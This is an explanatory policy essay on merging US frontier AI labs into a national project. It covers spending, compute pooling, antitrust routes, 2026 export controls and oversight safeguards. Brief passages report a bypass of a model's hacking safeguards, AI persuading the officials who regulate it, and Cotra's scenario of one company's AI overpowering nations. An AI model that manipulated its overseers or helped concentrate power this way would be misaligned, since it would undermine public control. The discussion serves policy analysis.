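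Companies now spend several times that share. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026) puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at 1.4 percent of output in 2025 and reports that forecasters expect about 3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects that five of these companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as the year before. It also projects that the whole American buildout will be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, electrification or highway booms were.

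| Spending | Share of US output | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | The whole program |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | Apollo alone, without the rest of NASA |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 | 1.4% | All their capital spending, including some unrelated to AI |
| US AI buildout, yearly average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% | A forecast for data centers, computing equipment and power |

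The first two figures come from the Congressional Research Service and are not strictly comparable with the others. The companies' spending includes ordinary cloud computers but leaves out some of the data centers they lease. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) therefore warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the headline number can overstate or understate AI spending. Epoch AI tries to isolate the AI part by extending the 2015 to 2022 trend in computer spending and counting only what companies have spent above it. The economics newsletter Apricitas gets about 3.5 percent of output with a much broader measure that includes all software. The basic result doesn't depend on the measure. If only a third of the cloud companies' spending in 2025 had gone to AI, that third would still have exceeded the Manhattan Project's peak share.

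Private investors fund what they expect to sell, so public money could still be useful for work with few customers, such as safety research or building the isolated data centers that RAND's highest security level requires. A government could fund both at several labs without merging them.

Private money could also run short. In 2026, for the first time, the five companies' capital spending is set to exceed the cash their businesses generate. They are making up the difference with leases, joint ventures and private loans. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the lenders depend on a small number of tenants, uncertain demand for AI and equipment that may soon be out of date. If the lending stopped, the labs might need a government rescue, as ICL did in 1981, or might have to sell themselves to stronger companies. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those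 in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Such mergers would be much more like the American defense mergers, which also followed a fall in spending, than like the Manhattan Project.

### No sole buyer to hold prices down

Carril and Duggan suspected that the Pentagon's buying power kept weapons prices down after the defense mergers. A merged AI project would lack that restraint. More than a billion people use AI, and businesses of every size pay for it, so no single customer could do the project much harm by leaving.

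Textbook economics gives a rough idea of what could happen to prices. Suppose a seller loses *e* percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent. Its most profitable price is then:

price = cost of serving one more request × *e* ÷ (*e* − 1)

If customers can easily switch to another lab, *e* might be 4, and the most profitable price is a third above cost. If a merger removes the other labs and *e* falls to 2, that price rises by 50 percent, to twice the cost. These values of *e* are invented, and the real values would depend on how many customers were willing to use Chinese models instead. A government that owned the project could also order it to charge less.

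A merged project would save some money by training one leading model instead of three, but it would be hard to check whether customers saw any of the savings. Soto and colleagues explain that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task, and that businesses may not pay the advertised rates. Computing has also been getting cheaper for years. A monopoly could therefore cut its prices every year and still charge far more than competing labs would have.

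Pooling compute for training could also raise prices, because the same chips serve customers. A project that used most of its chips for one training run would have fewer left to answer requests.

### What could a national project train?

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates the largest model that the United States could train by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private compute and spent as freely as it did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. The paper measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

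Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways. The first started with a budget of $244 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of GDP, the peak share for all of NASA, not just Apollo. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips to do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The second extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that one project got most of the chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, and could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run, and 10,000 times that used for GPT-4.

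Running all those chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find the power by using gas plants that companies already planned to build and by invoking the Defense Production Act. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost around $300 billion, less than half of what the five cloud companies are likely to spend in 2026. So private companies have already raised money on the scale of this imagined national project, but have divided it among many sites and customers.

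The known training runs since then have been far smaller. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, probably used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better results from the later stages of training than from enlarging the first. Labs seldom publish these figures, so the size of the largest run in 2026 is uncertain. If the record had grown fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would now be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fiftieth of Berg and Ho's figure, with a year left to reach it. No government has tried the kind of project they described, so their forecast remains untested.

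### How much time would pooling save?

Berg and Ho also estimated that pooling, without any extra money or power, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before and bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year.

A simpler example shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose three labs have equal amounts of compute and combine all of it, so that they can run a training job three times as large as any one of them could alone. If the compute available to each lab was growing fourfold a year anyway, each would have reached that size by itself after:

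ln 3 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months

The labs get this gain once. After the merger their compute grows at the same fourfold rate as before, so the project stays 9.5 months ahead of where a single lab would have been. The gain falls to about 8 months if compute is growing fivefold. It is also smaller if the labs are unequal, since a lab that already has half of the combined compute only doubles its own, which saves it 6 months.

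Any delay from the merger reduces the 9.5 months. If the labs put off their next big training run for a year while they choose a common code base and decide who is in charge, they end up 2.5 months behind. Their equipment could cause some of this delay. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, and software written for one runs badly or not at all on the other until engineers adapt it. The labs also rent much of their compute from cloud companies with data centers in different places, and a single training run across distant data centers needs very fast links.

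Larger runs also bring delays, since engineers usually test a method at several smaller sizes before they risk a huge run on it, and each test has to finish before the next can begin. Tripling the number of chips does not make the tests three times as fast. Berg and Ho suggest that this step-by-step testing may be part of the reason GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and effort than it expected.

### Three labs or one team?

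More compute may not be enough if the next improvement depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Suppose each of three labs has a 40 percent chance of finding the idea within a year. If they work independently, each has a 60 percent chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

Real labs are not independent. Their researchers read the same papers and move from one company to another, so all three labs may bet on the same approach. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they do, in which case they all succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success is then:

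0.5 × 40 percent + 0.5 × 78 percent ≈ 59 percent

A merged project with a single team would need to do better than 59 percent to justify itself on these grounds. It would have three times the staff and compute of one lab, but how much that helps depends on how easily people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at the same time, which Levin and Maas call the problem's "surface area". They argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its output on atomic research in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the parts were. DARPA made the mistake of spending too early on AI, putting about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 into a program to build intelligent machines, long before researchers understood what that would take.

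If tripling a team's resources raised its chance of success from 40 to 65 percent, merging three labs would improve the overall odds when the labs often had the same idea, but reduce them when the labs worked independently. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, partly because the labs keep their most promising research secret.

The merged project could also keep three rival teams, as the wartime atomic bomb program kept several ways of making fissile material. If the teams were as independent as the labs had been, the chance of success would be the same as before the merger. To be that independent, each team would need its own compute and the right to continue even if the project's leaders came to prefer another approach. But the 9.5 months in the earlier example came from putting every chip into one training job, which the project cannot do while reserving a third of the chips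 for each team. It could let the teams compete on small experiments and pool the chips only for the final run, but someone would then have to pick a winner from those small experiments.

A merger does have one clear advantage in spreading discoveries. Three separate labs will each try to keep their discoveries to themselves, and the other two have to make the same discovery on their own or wait for it to leak. A merged project can use a discovery everywhere at once, so it might make fewer discoveries than three labs and still get more out of each one.

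Management also varies from lab to lab, and it affects many small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to stop them. With three labs, the best-run one tends to set the pace for the others. A merged project would have one management team, which might be better or worse than the best of the three.

### Two mergers that have happened

The closest thing so far to a merger of frontier labs happened within Google. In April 2023 it combined Google Brain, a research group based in California, with DeepMind, a London lab it had bought in 2014. Both had been building large language models, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had recently drawn far more public attention than anything either had released. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, released its first Gemini models that December.

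Google went from merger to common product in eight months, while ICL needed six years. This was partly because Google already owned both groups and the computers they used. It didn't have to win over outside shareholders or get permission from regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to do both before they could combine anything, and they would start with different chips, customers and rules for releasing models.

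Gemini became one of the leading families of models. The merger may have helped by ending duplicate work, but Google also had its own chips, a very profitable search business and billions of people already using its products. The merger also isn't to blame for everything that has gone badly since. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that by August 2026 the next flagship model was months late and several senior people had left. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman and handed over its daily management. All this happened more than three years after the merger, amid fierce competition for researchers, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

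The departures show how a full merger would limit researchers' options when they leave. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company with three other prominent researchers who had worked at Google. The company aims to automate research. Dean said that working outside a public company would let them make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in the new firm and agreed to supply it with computing. Shazeer and Jumper could also join other frontier labs. A single merged project would have removed that option, and a national one might also have prevented Dean from starting a company.

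SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is a much weaker precedent. Elon Musk already controlled both the rocket company and the frontier lab. The lab gained access to SpaceX's money, and Musk said the two would build data centers in orbit. Two of xAI's founders left within weeks, but others had left before the deal, so it may not have been the reason. The deal did not combine the compute of two labs or end a rivalry between them, so it isn't evidence of whether pooling saves time. It does suggest that a lab short of money can find a rich partner without joining a competitor or a government.

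### Research without a finish line

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had clear endpoints, a working atomic bomb and a crewed Moon landing with a safe return. The Congressional Research Service cites this clarity as one of the main reasons the two projects are poor models for energy research, which has to serve several goals. AI research also lacks a clear endpoint. Its usual goal is artificial general intelligence, but people disagree about what would count, and a lab that reached it by one definition would almost certainly keep going.

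Choosing between methods is harder without a clear endpoint. General Groves could ask which process would produce enough uranium for a bomb soonest. The leaders of a merged AI project would have to rely on test scores, and they might drop a method that did badly on this year's tests but would have worked better in a larger model. Separate labs also make this mistake, but they are less likely to all make it at once.

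The value of gaining 9.5 months also becomes harder to judge. Arriving that much earlier may decide a race to a fixed point, but in a race with no end, the project has to defend its lead for as long as its rivals keep trying. Congress would also have no obvious moment to stop funding it, like the one it had when Apollo met its objectives.

AI also differs from all five cases in that the product is helping to develop its own successor. AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code and do a growing share of their research.

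This could make the timing of a merger much more important. Suppose AI researchers double the pace of progress. A project that is 9.5 months ahead then has a lead equal to 19 months at the old pace. But a lab that spends six months reorganizing misses what used to be a year of progress. AI might also shorten the reorganization, because a system that can write most of a lab's code can probably help adapt that code to another lab's chips.

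Merged labs could run their best AI model for research on every chip they own, whereas today each lab mostly relies on its own models. That would be a real gain if one model were much better at research than the others. But copies of one model have the same training and are likely to favor the same approaches, so three teams using it may have less independent ideas than three labs with different models. In the earlier example, if the chance that all three choose the same approach rises from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of finding the new idea falls from 59 to 48 percent. The merged project could reduce this risk by keeping each lab's models in use and applying them to different research, but it would then use some of its compute on models that are worse at research.

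## Who would control a merged AI lab

Someone would have to decide how many models a merged project kept, which teams got the chips and when to stop. In the United States, these decisions could fall to the labs' current owners, the government as a shareholder or customer, or officials who have no ownership stake but can delay a release. No statute clearly lets a president order private companies to merge, but the government has several weaker powers and used some of them on the frontier labs in 2026.

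### Six ways to combine or direct the labs

| Route | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Block a merger or attach conditions | Make unwilling companies merge |
| Exemption from Congress | Make a merger or joint work legal | Make anyone use the exemption |
| Defense Production Act | Put defense orders first and steer scarce supplies | Transfer ownership of a company |
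| Government equity stake | Provide votes, and sometimes vetoes | Outvote founders who hold a majority |
| Export controls | Stop a company supplying foreigners | Make a company build or share anything |
| Contract conditions | Set terms for what the government buys | Bind a company that refuses the contract |

Companies planning a large merger have to notify the antitrust agencies and wait, and an agency that objects has to persuade a court to stop the deal. The agencies' 2023 guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI, the concentration index that Carril and Duggan used, by more than 0.01 to a level above 0.18. If two labs each had 30 percent of the market, merging them would raise the index by 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18, eighteen times the 0.01 threshold. The labs could try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that one of them was about to fail.

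Congress could exempt the labs' merger from antitrust law, as it did for the merger of two rival football leagues in 1966. Two Louisiana legislators helped pass that exemption, and New Orleans soon got a team. An exemption for AI labs would give legislators a similar opportunity to ask for something in return.

The government could use the Defense Production Act to deprive other developers of compute, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. The act also gives companies an antitrust defense for carrying out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements, and these agreements might cover joint safety work. The government can no longer requisition property under the act, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

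Buying shares gives the government less control than it might seem to. In 2025 the U.S. government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It got more say over U.S. Steel from a single "golden share," which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

Contracts give the government power only over companies that want its business or fear losing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work, and that the administration has since fought in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own classified contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic. A merged lab would be in a stronger bargaining position, because the Pentagon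 would have no other frontier lab to sign with.

### The June export-control order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute authorizing it to do so.

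Ten days later the Commerce Department found a statute it could use, and Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time.

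Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says another American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the letter had not specified the security concern. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

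The legal dispute was over whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because a user sends questions and gets answers without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from one of the same controls, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Mayer Brown adds that three published Commerce opinions had treated remote access to software as outside the rules, and that Congress was considering a bill to cover it.

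An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. The government obtained these commitments in eighteen days, using a power with a doubtful legal basis. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

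OpenAI also changed its plans at the government's request, limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26. It reportedly got approval for a wide release on July 8. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards the result as licensing in all but name, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the center-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

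In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. If the labs had merged, the same letter would have shut off the best Western models for everyone, including the government's own contractors. An administration might therefore hesitate to send it. It might also find that it could control the whole industry by threatening one company.

### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would merge the labs. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

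Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would put the informal system of 2026 into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations to do the checking. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require people to oversee automated research.

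That last power would give the government much of the control over pace that merger supporters want, without a merger. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and the draft has one Republican sponsor.

### Which kinds of capture would carry over?

Local jobs would probably win a merged lab less political support than they won Apollo, which employed far more people. The labs employ thousands, and a finished data center needs few workers. The Center for American Progress describes public distrust of AI as turning into anger at data centers, so a legislator may gain more by opposing one than by attracting one. But people's investments could create some of the support that factory jobs once did, because a rule that slowed a merged lab would alarm anyone whose savings were in AI companies or their suppliers.

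Staff moving between the lab and its overseers would be a bigger problem than it is in the defense industry. Few people can judge a frontier model, and most of them work for the labs. An official who wanted to return to that work would have only one possible employer in the West, and so might be reluctant to delay its next release.

The government would also depend on one supplier, as the Air Force did on United Launch Alliance. SpaceX eventually broke that monopoly because NASA had paid it to develop a rocket for another purpose. A new AI lab trying to break a similar monopoly would need chips and researchers that the merged project already had.

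The Commerce Department already has several of the conflicting jobs that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. It promotes American exports, decides which ones to restrict and has begun taking stakes in chip companies. All three bills would make it the AI regulator too. The White House has a similar overlap. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which would help review any merger, and is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force.

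The state can also pressure the supplier. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases, in which a president gives one political party early access to a new model or delays a company's release to help a competitor the president's family has invested in. If the approval process were secret, nobody outside it could rule out either case. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of lasting authoritarian rule as high under a US national project and medium if private labs continue with little regulation. These ratings are judgments, but they are consistent with the worry that a merger would leave a president with only one company to pressure.

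### What earlier overseers did not face

AI models are harder to inspect than rockets. Von Braun's engineers could take a rocket stage apart and find a rag in it, but even a model's developers cannot read most of what its weights do and learn about it mainly through tests. The government has often seen only the tests that companies chose to run. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that President Biden's 2023 order made developers report safety results but never required particular tests. In June 2026 officials learned about the weakness in Anthropic's safeguards from another company. A merger would leave fewer rivals with both the skill to find such a flaw and a reason to report it.

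Unlike a rocket, an AI system can also talk to the people who regulate it, and it might persuade them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI could out-persuade debate champions.

A lab's models may influence government more through ordinary advice than through propaganda. Officials who use a lab's model to summarize evidence or draft rules are taking advice from the company they regulate. When there are several labs, an auditor can use one company's model to check another's, but a merged project would remove that option.

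Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how this dependence could grow much deeper. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in ability. The police and the army might then have to rely on one company's AI for protection, even against that AI. Cotra considers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Both requirements would need outside verification. Requiring sales also conflicts with the reasons for restricting Mythos, since hackers could buy the model too.

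The labs' ownership structures also limit outside control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its board, so the government could buy a large stake without gaining the power to choose most of the directors. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Alphabet's two founders have long held a majority of its shareholder votes. A voluntary merger of the three companies would therefore need the support of the trust, the foundation and Alphabet's founders. These arrangements can protect a lab's mission from impatient shareholders, but they don't give the public a vote.

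### Five safeguards

There is a strong rationale for separating promotion from regulation, but little direct evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission lost public trust while doing both, and NASA made its flight safety office independent only after the 1967 fire, but neither case shows how much separation improved safety. A separate regulator can also be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents and give it no credit for useful products. Supporters of nuclear power often make this complaint about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For AI, Congress could put the regulator outside the Commerce Department. Inside a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the people who estimate risks separate from those who manage them.

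Keeping a second supplier is the option with the best evidence behind it. A second supplier gave NASA a working capsule when Boeing's failed, and competition brought down the price of military launches. For AI, this would mean stopping short of a full merger and keeping at least two labs with enough compute to train frontier models, though Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. A cheaper version would give a second company a copy of the weights and the right to run them, much as Intel licensed its processor designs to AMD in the 1980s because IBM wanted a second source. The government could then keep using existing models if the merged lab failed. But the second company might not be able to train the next model, and thieves would have another copy to steal.

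NASA's engineers show both the value and the limits of technical staff in government. General Phillips understood what was wrong at North American, but his criticism became milder as it passed up the hierarchy. AI oversight in 2026 had a more basic problem. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told PYMNTS that the administration had not hired the experts it needed and had an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals. The June order did tell the federal personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists (The Washington Times, 2026). They could help evaluate a model's hacking skills, but evaluating other dangers would require different expertise. Fees from the labs could pay for competitive salaries, just as reactor owners' fees fund most nuclear regulation, but after a merger one company would pay nearly all of them.

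Setting an end date for public funding worked for SEMATECH, after one extension, largely because its members were already paying half. Frontier labs depend much less on subsidies, so an end date would be more useful for a legal privilege, such as an antitrust exemption or priority access to chips. Even then, Congress may keep extending the privilege, as it has done with the Defense Production Act, which it has renewed dozens of times since 1950. An end date would also do little to reverse a completed merger, because the researchers would still know each other's secrets.

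The public has learned a great deal from published audits, but the audits have rarely forced a change. GAO showed that savings from the defense mergers were doubtful after the companies had combined, and Congress kept funding the Space Launch System after NASA's inspector general published its cost. Even so, secrecy is worse, since senators learned of the Phillips report only after the Apollo 1 fire. Auditors of an AI lab could withhold details that would help an attacker and still report which tests a model failed and whether the lab released it anyway.

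### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, six companies, including the three leading labs, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

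Embedded evaluators go further because they work inside a lab. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but the company sets the scope of the work with them, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays.

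Embedding evaluators in labs addresses the government's lack of knowledge better than a test just before release, since an evaluator who sees daily work can notice a problem nobody thought to test for. METR's presence in both labs may also help it recognize when one is unusually careless. But the evaluators cannot stop a release. The outside contractor that warned about fire on Apollo had the same weakness. The SAFE AI Act would pair embedded government evaluators with an official who can block a model.

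Voluntary access for evaluators depends partly on having more than one lab. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators today, customers and legislators could ask why OpenAI had kept its own. A merged lab would face no such comparison, so its evaluators would need a legal right to stay.
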